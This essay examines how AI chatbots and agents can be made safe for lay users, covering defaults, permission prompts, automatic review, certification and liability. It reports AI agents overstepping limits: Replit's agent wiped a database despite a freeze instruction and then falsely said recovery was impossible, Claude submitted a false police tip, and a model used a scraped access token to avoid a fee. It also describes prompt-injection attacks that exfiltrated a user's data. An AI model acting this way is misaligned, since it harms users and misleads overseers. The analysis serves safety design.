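Nobody can reasonably expect a ten-year-old or a person in a suicidal crisis to use a chatbot skilfully. Their protection has to come from defaults, the settings that apply when a user does nothing. For a child, a default might block sexual role-play and alert a parent to signs of self-harm. For a person in crisis, it might withhold information about suicide methods and offer a direct link to a helpline.

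A product can only apply defaults for children if it can identify them. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would estimate users' ages and treat people as under 18 when it wasn't sure. Suppose 10 of every 100 users are children, and a system correctly flags nine of them but also flags nine of the 90 adults. Half the people it flags are adults, who have to prove their age, and one child still gets the adult version. Inconveniencing nine adults to protect nine children seems reasonable, but the adult version also needs good protections for people in crisis, partly because some of its users will be children.

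Such protections also have to keep working in long conversations, where OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable. A person in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours, so a test that ends after two or three messages could miss the most important failures.

The AI Act asks providers of high-risk systems to consider whether their products are likely to harm people under 18. But the largest of Sayres and colleagues' four studies excluded anyone under 21 and all questions about mental health, and the Boston study also excluded children and mental health problems. Although these exclusions protected vulnerable people from an experimental product, they leave designers with little evidence about the users who most need safe defaults.

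### Guessing who is an expert

A product might try to detect how much each user knows and adjust its answers, giving a pharmacist a short technical reply and a lay user a longer one in plain language. Li and colleagues built a workplace assistant that did this, and their results show that it could easily misjudge how much a user knew.

In 1,198 questions that people had already put to the assistant, experts wrote longer sentences and used more of the product's technical terms than intermediate users, so both seemed to be good clues to expertise. But in the timed exam, novices' questions averaged 20 words and two technical terms, while experts' averaged 11 words and 1.2 terms. A language model that judged expertise from the wording also rated the novices as more expert than the experts.

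The novices had copied from the exam questions, often word for word, although the researchers had asked them not to. Li and colleagues suggest that the novices didn't know how to break the problem down. An assistant that judged expertise by wording would therefore have given short, technical answers to the people least able to follow them. This didn't happen in the experiment because the assistant used job roles instead.

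A chatbot could easily make the same mistake with health questions. A patient who copies "stage 3b chronic kidney disease" from a hospital letter may sound like a doctor. If the chatbot then leaves out the basic warning about ibuprofen, the technical wording has made the answer more dangerous. Chatbots would be safer if they asked people how much detail they want and gave everyone the facts their safety depends on.

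Even a correct guess about a user's expertise may not help much. When the assistant adapted its answers, novices' average score rose from 49% to 56%, but intermediate users' fell from 56% to 51%. With four or five people in each group, neither change is strong evidence. Novices liked the longer explanations when they had time to read them, but found them less useful under time pressure. A button for a shorter answer would solve that problem better than any estimate of expertise.

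### Encryption that users don't have to operate

Encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, is an encouraging precedent. For years, people who wanted it had to operate it themselves, and most couldn't. In 1999, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve experienced email users 90 minutes to send signed and encrypted messages with the program PGP 5.0. Only a third succeeded. Three people accidentally sent the secret information unencrypted, and several others used the wrong key.

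In a 2007 experiment, researchers removed the signs of encryption from a bank's website, and none of the ordinary users who took part withheld their password for that reason. Banks had for years been telling customers to look for the padlock.

Encryption became common when other people set it up for users. From late 2015, a nonprofit service called Let's Encrypt gave website owners free certificates, the digital documents that encrypted sites need, which software could install and renew automatically. Browsers also began to label unencrypted pages as "not secure", which put pressure on website owners to encrypt them. The share of page visits that were encrypted rose from under 40% in 2015 to about 81% by early 2020. In 2016, WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion people without requiring them to know what an encryption key was.

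Whitten and Tygar's participants could have had more training, but it would have reached only a few people, and its effects would have worn off. Changing the default protected everybody, including people who had never heard of encryption. It also removed most of the gap between experts and novices for this risk.

The precedent has limits, because encryption stops outsiders from reading what someone sends to a website but doesn't stop the site's owner from misusing it. Criminals got certificates too, and by 2020 most phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, had the padlock. Google removed the padlock from Chrome's address bar in 2023, partly because many people thought it meant that a site was trustworthy.

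A computer can also check a certificate by following exact rules, but it has no such rules for checking whether a sore knee needs a doctor. Encryption is therefore a good model for the parts of an AI product that can run the same way for everyone, such as a lookup in a medicines database, but a much weaker one for open-ended advice.

### Should AI be easy to use?

In *Should Computers Be Easy To Use?*, Sarkar (2023) disputes the assumption behind all this, that designers should ask as little of users as possible. He argues that pursuing simplicity limits what people can do with complex software, such as spreadsheets and music production programs. In his best example, people once wrote equations as ordinary sentences, which needed no new notation. Algebraic symbols were harder to learn, but they made much more advanced work possible.

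Sarkar blames the market for part of the problem. Buyers often judge software within minutes, so each company gains by making its product look easy, even if that makes it less useful over the years. A company that builds a more powerful product that is harder to use risks losing customers to its rivals. He compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

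His argument is persuasive for software that people use throughout a career, and he applies it only to such software. A programmer who works with an AI agent every day may well benefit from a demanding interface. The woman with the sore knee may ask about ibuprofen once in her life, so she would have no later chance to use what she learned from one. The same general chatbot serves both, which makes it hard to choose how demanding its interface should be.

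Potts and Sudhof want interfaces that encourage people to question and refine AI output. The objection is that people will ignore this encouragement or switch to a product without it. Sarkar notes that users often ignore pop-up tips in software. He thinks they would be more willing to learn ahead of time, citing the millions who follow Excel tutorials on TikTok. That shows an interest in learning, but watching a short video doesn't make someone proficient with spreadsheets.

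In the most relevant experiment on added effort, from 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard had 199 people make decisions about food with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's suggestion or click to see it. They followed the AI's mistakes less often than people who received a suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, so added effort could widen the gap between users while improving the average.

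Participants in Google's experiments, run by Breda and colleagues, only had to describe their own symptoms, which requires no special knowledge, whereas Buçinca's had to think harder about a decision. That makes questions from the AI a better fit for lay users than instructions to think critically about its answer. People may still leave before they finish. Of the about 40,000 people who enrolled in the study, roughly a third completed a conversation. They weren't paying customers, and some may have had no symptoms to report, so it's unclear how many were deterred by the questions.

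None of these experiments let people switch to a rival product. A chatbot that asks six questions first could give better answers and still lose users to one that replies at once, especially since participants in Sayres and colleagues' study showed no clear preference for using the AI that asked more questions again.

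## What changes when AI acts on the user's behalf?

A chatbot's answer has no effect until the user reads it and acts on it, but an agent can delete files, send messages or pay bills on its own. The user may read nothing until the agent reports that the job is done.

An agent requires more of its user than a chatbot does. Before it starts, the user has to decide what it may access, such as an inbox, a folder or a bank card. While it works, the user may have to approve individual steps. Afterwards, somebody has to notice any harm, which may have happened on a website the user has never visited.

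### What a permission prompt asks

Many agents stop before a risky step and ask for permission. Suppose the woman with the sore knee asks an agent on her laptop to free up space. It looks through her files, then shows her the command `rm -r ~/Pictures/Summer-copy` and three buttons: allow once, always allow and refuse.

She would have to know that `rm` deletes things and that `-r` makes it delete everything in the folder. She could look that up, but it wouldn't tell her whether the folder contains copies. The agent may have guessed that it does from the folder's name. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar mistake, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it.

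She would also need to know whether she could get the photos back. Files deleted with this command don't go to the bin, and if the folder is synchronised with an online service, they may disappear from her phone too. Then she would have to judge whether the step was necessary, since clearing out old downloads might have freed enough space. Deciding whether to click "always allow" is harder still, because she would have to judge future commands that she hasn't seen.

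Most of this is computer knowledge, which she lacks. The one thing she knows better than any expert is how much the photos matter to her, and the prompt doesn't include a question about that.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a later figure of 97%. By then, 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about certain kinds of shell commands.

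Users who approve almost every step aren't necessarily careless, because most steps are harmless. Suppose one approval prompt in 500 is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes 30 seconds. A careful user would spend more than four hours reading to catch one bad command, while a user who approved everything would be right 99.8% of the time. Users can naturally get into the habit of clicking "allow" without reading, and many harmless prompts will have strengthened that habit by the time a dangerous one appears.

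In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user would. But they were professional testers and knew that somebody was evaluating them, so it's hard to see why lay users would do better.

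Consent normally means that a person understood a proposal and could have refused it. Someone who presses "allow" regardless of what the prompt contains hasn't agreed to anything in particular, although the record will show that a human approved the step. The prompt then makes the user responsible without giving them much control.

People do seem to pay attention to some requests for approval. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Plans come up less often than commands, and users can judge whether a plan matches what they want.

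### Instructions hidden in a web page

An agent that reads web pages, emails or documents may come across text that an attacker wrote to make it do something the user never asked for. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because the agent's model receives both the user's request and the material it reads as text, and has no completely reliable way to tell which parts are instructions it should follow.

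A user can't reasonably be expected to spot such a passage. It may be invisible on the screen, and the agent may open dozens of pages that the user never looks at. The conversation may not reveal it either. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) shows an ordinary-looking chat with Claude. By the time Claude finished its reply, it had sent Paul's name, his employer and the answers to his security questions to an attacker, played by Paul himself.

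Estimates of how often such attacks work vary widely. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm hired by Anthropic, tried 72 attacks ten times each on three Claude models with automatic review switched on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its own review, succeeded 5.83% of the time. But only 0.09% of attacks on recent Claude models succeeded even without the review, so the test gives little evidence of how much the review adds. The attacks had also been designed against an older Claude model, and a real attacker would adapt to the current one. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one researcher misled the agent up to 80% of the time, and that Anthropic considered the behaviour to be working as designed.

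### Software that its owner can't read

Agents also let people build software without reading any of the code, which is known as vibe coding. They can check whether the program works by using it, but that doesn't reveal security flaws. For example, a booking website can show each customer their own details correctly and still let a stranger download every customer's details.

In 2025 the security company Veracode gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 language models and found a known type of security flaw in 45% of the results. Larger and newer models were no safer. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws, but academic researchers found an even higher rate of insecure code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Songwen Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 200 tasks from real software projects. The best agent produced working code for 61% of them, but code that was both working and secure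 for only 10.5%. Adding hints about possible flaws to the request didn't solve the problem. Flaws would be less common in typical work, since the researchers chose tasks on which human programmers had already introduced one. The models tested are also now old.

Those tests measured code straight from the models. Evidence about what non-programmers publish is thinner, but it is consistent with those results. In spring 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for the software company Replit, helped scan 1,645 applications built with Lovable, a competing product aimed at people who don't program. In 170 of them, outsiders could read data such as names and email addresses because nobody had set proper access rules. Early in 2026 the security firm Wiz found much the same fault in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder said he had written none of its code. The database exposed about 35,000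 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords.

An owner can also lose data while the agent is still building an application. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using Replit's agent to build an application for business contacts. After more than a week, he told the agent to change nothing without his permission. When one of its queries returned no results, the agent treated this as a fault and, without asking, ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

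The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and it worked. A less persistent user might have believed the agent and lost the data. His instruction in the chat had been clear, but nothing in the software enforced it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would keep the development database separate from the live one, which protects even users who would never have thought to ask for it.

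### Experts missed things too

Anthropic's staff presumably know as much about Claude as anybody does. Yet Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of model action that they hadn't intended, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

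Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms in general. On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a form telling the police that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

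Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police nine or ten days after that. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police hadn't known about it either. Their records showed that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded, so the spam label stopped it before Anthropic or the police noticed it. Anthropic describes the impact of all these cases as minimal, which seems fair, but it couldn't have known in advance that the impact would be small.

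Bot Mutiny reports that an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project when the model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. A lay user who wanted the same statistics would have received the numbers and had no reason to wonder how the model got them.

Reviewing the records is difficult even for the company that holds them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers earlier and more serious cases, in which Claude broke into outside systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of records containing a fourth, from January 2026, which was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked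 relevant, a task that would have taken one person more than 75 years of full-time work at a minute per transcript.

AI agents can surprise even experienced users. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026), a veteran programmer, describes asking an agent why an unwanted scrollbar had appeared in his software. He left the room for a few minutes and came back to find it opening browser windows, which he hadn't asked it to do and had thought it couldn't do. No harm resulted, but users can hardly set limits on abilities they don't know an agent has.

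User skill helps with parts of the job, such as keeping backups and recovering from trouble, which experts did more often in Anthropic's study of Claude Code. But better training wouldn't have let anyone read millions of transcripts, and professional testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so it would be misleading to call all this a gap in user skill. For permission prompts, agents may resemble the hypothetical system B from the start of this discussion, which failed experts and novices at the same unacceptably high rate. The number of steps to approve will grow as agents take on longer tasks.

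### What could replace the user's approval?

The simplest alternative is to give an agent very little access. If the Philadelphia test had run on copies of web pages, no tip could have reached the police. After the incident, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic says running an agent in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the computer, is safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new ability. A lay user can't do that, so the developer would have to choose sensible limits. Narrow limits also make the agent less useful, since it can't answer people's email without access to it. Even read-only access isn't always harmless. Paul looked for his way out through Claude's web browsing, even though the tool for opening pages was designed only to read them.

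Reversible actions help when an agent does have access. Claude Code can edit files inside a project without asking, because programmers normally keep earlier versions they can go back to. Similarly, an agent could move the woman's photos to a bin for 30 days instead of deleting them. This works only if she notices in time, and it wouldn't have helped with a mistake that took 72 days to find. Some actions can't be undone at all, such as sending a message or leaking security answers, although the user can at least apologize for a message.

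A spending limit caps what a user can lose on purchases, even if the user doesn't understand how the loss might happen. An agent with a prepaid card holding £50 can't lose more than £50 of its owner's money, whether it misreads a request or buys from a fraudulent website. The limit has to apply to total spending, because an agent restricted to £50 per purchase could make twenty purchases. A spending limit is one of the few safeguards that a lay user can set as well as an expert can, but it doesn't protect photos or private data.

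Automatic review has been measured more than the other alternatives. In Anthropic's version, a second model reviews each potentially damaging action before it happens. It sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

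| Test | Dangerous actions that got through |
|---|---|
| Human testers, 1,053 planted commands | 86.4% |
| Automatic review, the same commands | 11% |
| Automatic review, 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% |
| Automatic review, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |

The 17% and 5.7% come from an earlier version than the 11%, 52 cases is a small sample, and Anthropic sells the product. Still, the gap between the first two rows is too big for these limitations to explain. The review blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the review had let through. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

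Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own settings and may have chosen different ones for different kinds of work.

The reviewer could be stricter. Its fast first stage missed only 6.6% of the 52 real cases, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At those rates, if an agent took 10,000 actions and 20 were dangerous, the full system would stop about 17 of the 20 and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. Since a false alarm usually leads only to another attempt, a developer could accept more of them for users who can't repair the damage.

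Anthropic concedes that automatic review may be a step backwards for people who carefully review changes to important systems, and it still recommends that people check such changes themselves. Few lay users can do this. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, which will bring it to many people who don't program.

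Lay users may get less protection from the reviewer than programmers do. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, for example because they had asked the agent to "clean up" something. Lay users probably make more such vague requests, since they don't know which details to specify. The agent could ask a user whether they want to delete 400 photos for good, which they can answer without knowing what `rm` means.

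## Who could vouch for AI on behalf of its users?

A lay user who can't check an AI's work has to trust either the AI or someone who has checked it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) examined the human version of this problem by asking how a novice who can't judge a subject and has no time to learn it can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree.

The philosopher Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use. Suppose two chatbots give the woman with the sore knee opposite answers about ibuprofen.

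| Evidence | What she has today | What an institution could add |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Two fluent explanations | Pharmacists' review of both |
| Agreement from other experts | Answers from more chatbots | Measurements of how often chatbots share mistakes |
| Ratings and credentials | A familiar brand | A licence or a test certificate |
| Interests and biases | A general idea that companies want customers | Disclosure rules, and testers the company doesn't choose |
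| Track record | Her own past questions | Results from thousands of users |

### What a novice can find out alone

A novice who can't follow two experts' arguments may still notice that one of them answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thinks this is reasonable evidence of expertise. He trusts quick, smooth replies less, because a well-coached witness can give them too. A chatbot can reply smoothly to almost any objection within seconds, whether or not it is right, so neither sign helps the novice much in judging it.

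Asking more chatbots may not help either. Goldman shows that the value of a second opinion depends on this ratio:

*chance that the second expert agrees when the first is right ÷ chance that the second agrees when the first is wrong*

Suppose the first chatbot answers "safe" for 90% of safe combinations and 30% of dangerous ones. If she initially thought safe and dangerous equally likely, its "safe" should make her 75% sure the combination is safe. A "safe" from a second, equally good chatbot that makes its mistakes independently would raise that to 90%. But if the second always gives the same answer as the first, its answer adds no evidence, and she should stay at 75% however many such chatbots she asks. Real chatbots' mistakes probably overlap in part, since they learn from much of the same text, but she has no way to measure how much.

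A company's interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. A gap that large is a good reason to want some tests of AI that its developer hasn't paid for, even though drug companies may choose more promising drugs to study.

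Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone can later easily check many claims that only an expert can make. For example, anyone can check a predicted eclipse by watching the sky that day, even though few people can calculate the date. Similarly, a passenger can find out at the station whether a chatbot gave the right train time.

Medical advice is harder to check this way. If the woman takes ibuprofen and feels fine, she can't tell whether the advice was good or she was lucky. If the advice harms one user in a thousand, the other 999 will think the chatbot has a good record. The company may also have replaced the model since she last used the chatbot.

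An institution can pool those thousand experiences. Goldman adds that once people have used results to verify a few experts, those experts can train and assess others. Patients benefit from this when they trust a doctor's licence without knowing any medicine. They still need to know which licences indicate competence, and this is much easier when one well-known body issues them.

### How a medicine reaches the open shelf

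Non-prescription medicines are probably the most developed example of testing whether lay people can use something dangerous without supervision. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine needs a prescription. Before a company can sell a medicine without one, it may have to run up to three kinds of consumer study, as well as the usual studies of safety and effectiveness.

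The first kind checks whether people understand the label. US law requires label wording "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual", and the FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) explains how to test for this. Participants answer questions about invented people, such as whether Sally, who is pregnant, may take Drug X. A guess would be right half the time, so interviewers also ask for reasons. The FDA recommends including enough people who read poorly, and identifying them with a reading test because years of schooling don't reliably show how well someone reads.

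In the second kind, people decide whether the medicine suits their own health. The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) sets out several ways to score their decisions, which can give very different results. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people:

| | Medicine suits them | Medicine doesn't suit them |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to take it | 860 | 40 |
| Chose not to | 40 | 60 |

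Overall, 92% chose correctly, but only 60% of the 100 people the medicine could harm did. The FDA recommends that the company choose its main measure before the study starts and discuss it with the agency, which makes it harder for the company to pick a favorable one afterwards.

The third kind, an actual-use study, follows people who take the medicine at home without supervision. It is necessary because, as the FDA warns, understanding a label doesn't predict what someone will do. People may also choose a medicine correctly and then take too much of it.

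For the first two kinds of study, the FDA recommends setting a target in advance, based on how much harm a mistake could do. A study passes only if the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, the range of plausible true values, is above the target. With a target of 85%, a study in which 90 of 100 people chose correctly would fail, because the range starts at about 82%. A study in which 360 of 400 chose correctly would pass, although the percentage is the same.

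### One approval and one refusal

In July 2023 the FDA approved Opill, the first daily contraceptive pill for sale without a prescription in the United States. In the actual-use study, nearly 900 people reported taking it on about 92% of days. But about 30% reported taking more pills than they had received, so the data were unreliable. The FDA's advisers still voted 17 to 0 in favour. They had decades of evidence that the pill was safe, and many people's alternative was a less effective contraceptive or none.

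Merck's attempt to sell a low dose of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, without a prescription went worse. Doctors had prescribed lovastatin since 1987, so its effects were well known. But buyers had to know their cholesterol levels and count their risk factors for heart disease to tell whether it suited them. In Merck's study, only about a tenth of the roughly 1,000 people who took it met every condition on the label. The FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 against it in 2005, and the agency rejected it that year and again in 2008.

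The two decisions are consistent because the FDA judged how well people could use each medicine, as well as the medicine itself. Anyone considering Opill knows whether they want to avoid pregnancy, but few people know their cholesterol level without a test.

Software may be able to help with such decisions. The FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) allows some medicines to be sold without a prescription if the company adds a safeguard that ensures people choose or use them correctly. A trial published the same year tested a web application as the safeguard for rosuvastatin, another cholesterol drug. The application asked 1,196 people about their health and test results, then told them whether they could take the drug. Participants' initial results matched a clinician's assessment in 90.7% of cases, and 98.1% of participants met the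 standard for correct use by the end. These results suggest that a fixed set of questions can do much of what a printed label couldn't, though they aren't directly comparable with Merck's because the drug and method were different.

### Answers first, explanations later

A company can pass all these tests without knowing how its medicine works, as aspirin shows. Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, dates aspirin's discovery to 1897 and the explanation of how it works to 1995. Others would date the explanation to 1971, when John Vane showed that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain.

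Zittrain, a law professor, calls this gap between knowing that something works and knowing why "intellectual debt". He thinks such debt is often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody understood it. But without a theory, it is hard to predict how something will behave in unusual conditions. For example, students at MIT changed a photo of a cat so slightly that people could see no difference, yet Google's image recognition system labelled it guacamole.

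Systems that work well alone can also behave badly together. In 2011 one bookseller on Amazon automatically priced a biology book at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival charged 1.27059 times the first seller's. Each round of repricing multiplied the price by about 1.27, and the book eventually cost more than $1.7 million. Both rules were simple and had presumably worked well for other books. Medicines pose a similar problem because they can interact, and testing every pair takes 45 tests for ten medicines and 4,950 for a hundred.

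Zittrain proposes a "balance sheet" that records where society relies on answers nobody can explain. When an AI system becomes widely used, its maker might have to deposit the data and algorithms where academics could examine them. Companies would lose some secrecy, but testers would no longer depend on whatever access each company chose to give.

### The same three tests for a health chatbot

Approving a product for lay use therefore does not require knowing how it works internally. The three consumer tests would be harder to apply to a chatbot than to a box of tablets, mainly because a chatbot has no fixed label.

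Researchers could test comprehension by showing people with a wide range of reading skills a chatbot's replies to common questions and asking them to explain what to do and when to get help. The FDA suggests writing labels at the level of an American fourth or fifth grader, roughly a ten-year-old. Testers could check whether the chatbot's replies meet that standard when users write in simple language.

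Self-selection would require people to recognise when the chatbot is unsuitable for their problem. Someone with chest pain needs an ambulance, and someone with a rare condition may need a specialist. As with medicines, testers should recruit many people with dangerous conditions and report their results separately.

In the Oxford trial, people using chatbots chose the right action less than half the time, far below what a regulator would probably accept for emergencies. The trial used written scenarios, so a regulator would still need a study of people with real symptoms.

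An actual-use study would give people the chatbot for several weeks, then use interviews and medical records to find out what they had done. It would need a comparison group using ordinary search engines, because a chatbot that makes some mistakes may still be better than what people would use instead. It would also need about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects one user in a thousand.

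The FDA may recommend another consumer study when a company changes a label substantially. A chatbot's developer could likewise repeat the tests after a major update. Repeating them after every small change would be impractical, so a regulator would have to decide which changes require retesting, perhaps with a shorter set of automatic tests to catch unexpected ones.

### An AI prescriber in Utah

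Utah is testing a narrower product under closer supervision. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI can issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the AI chooses from a short list of creams and other treatments for the skin. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that any other kind of medicine requires one of the company's clinicians. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

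| Stage | Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or referral to a clinician |

To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval, 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events. If 95% means the observed percentage, 95 matches in the first 100 cases would meet the agreement requirement. Under the FDA's rule for consumer studies, even 99 matches would fall short, because the plausible range for the true agreement rate would start just below 95%.

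The safety target is also weaker than it sounds. Even if one patient in a thousand had a serious reaction, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but the same numbers wouldn't justify letting an AI prescribe heart medicines. KSL reports that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests may have caught many mistakes, but they couldn't have shown how patients would use the treatments.

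Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla can't advertise in a way that implies the state endorses it. A patient may still reasonably assume that the state wouldn't allow unsafe prescriptions, and feel reassured even though the state has explicitly declined to vouch for the product.

An earlier Utah pilot lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 190 common drugs, excluding painkillers and ADHD drugs, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, which has only an advisory role, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, explaining in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The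 law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents reported so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk.

The state's answer was reasonable for that stage, but it didn't settle how much evidence would justify removing the doctors. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a physician who described Doctronic's pilot as "giving something that is not human a medical license." He and other experts think AI prescribers should meet standards comparable to those for doctors. But a doctor's licence covers a very wide range of work, so an AI that can treat only acne could reasonably face a narrower exam.

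### What should a certificate certify?

A general certificate of "safe AI" would give users little useful information, because a system can be excellent at one task and poor at another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a "Validity Case" for each claim that an institution wants to rely on. The institution would state the claim, give the evidence, and explain which people and settings it covers. Independent reviewers would examine it, and someone would keep monitoring the results. If the evidence did not support the claim, the institution would have to narrow the claim, collect more evidence or withdraw it, and reconsider decisions it had already made.

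For example, good evidence supports the claim that an AI can detect a certain level of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the eye. That evidence doesn't establish that the AI can decide on treatment, or that it will work in a clinic with poor cameras. A certificate for the first claim could help patients, as long as the company offering the AI didn't present it as proof of the other two.

Independent testers need protection from the companies they test. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed how factories got their pollution auditors. Normally each factory chose and paid its own. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random to some factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met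 the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, it isn't clear which mattered most, but all of them could be made in AI testing.

Utah is working with third-party evaluators on its medical AI pilots, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* (2026). Its agreement with Nolla lets the company share anonymised patient data with auditors the state has vetted. Much of the routine information still comes from Nolla itself, which sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has treated and what happened to them.

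Insurers could also do some of the testing. In the 1890s American fire insurers funded a laboratory to test electrical equipment, because they had to pay for the fires that faulty equipment caused. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on many appliances. An insurer that has to pay for harm caused by an AI product has a similar reason to examine the product. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that Doctronic has an AI malpractice policy, which it describes as the first of its kind.

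### Making the maker pay for foreseeable mistakes

That incentive depends on who is legally responsible. Suppose asking users about their other medicines would cost a chatbot company £20,000 in lost business per million conversations, but would prevent an injury costing £50,000. A company that doesn't have to compensate the injured user saves £20,000 by leaving the question out, whereas one that does saves £30,000 by including it. Liability can therefore encourage better design without requiring a regulator to specify the question or anyone to train the user.

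The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a company's servers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Makers can't avoid this liability through their terms of use. A substantial software update can count as a new product, which matters for chatbots because developers change them often.

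Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, including some kinds of misuse. A patient who doesn't mention a water tablet is behaving predictably, so a health chatbot that never asks about other medicines could well be defective. A court may still reduce compensation if the user was partly at fault.

The directive doesn't make clear whether it covers a chatbot's answers. Its introductory text says that information isn't a product, so the contents of an e-book don't count. A chatbot is software, but what it gives the user is largely information. A lawyer for the woman with the sore knee would argue that the software was defective because it didn't ask a question, while the company would compare the chatbot's answer to a passage in a book. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it wouldn't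 help someone whose only loss was money spent on the wrong airfare.

American courts face a similar problem. An appeals court protected the publisher of the mushroom guide partly because it distinguished a book's ideas from a physical product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas it expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court tested the distinction. For AI prescriptions, Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, told Marketplace that courts hadn't worked out whether the AI company takes on a doctor's usual responsibility, mostly because the question hadn't come before them.

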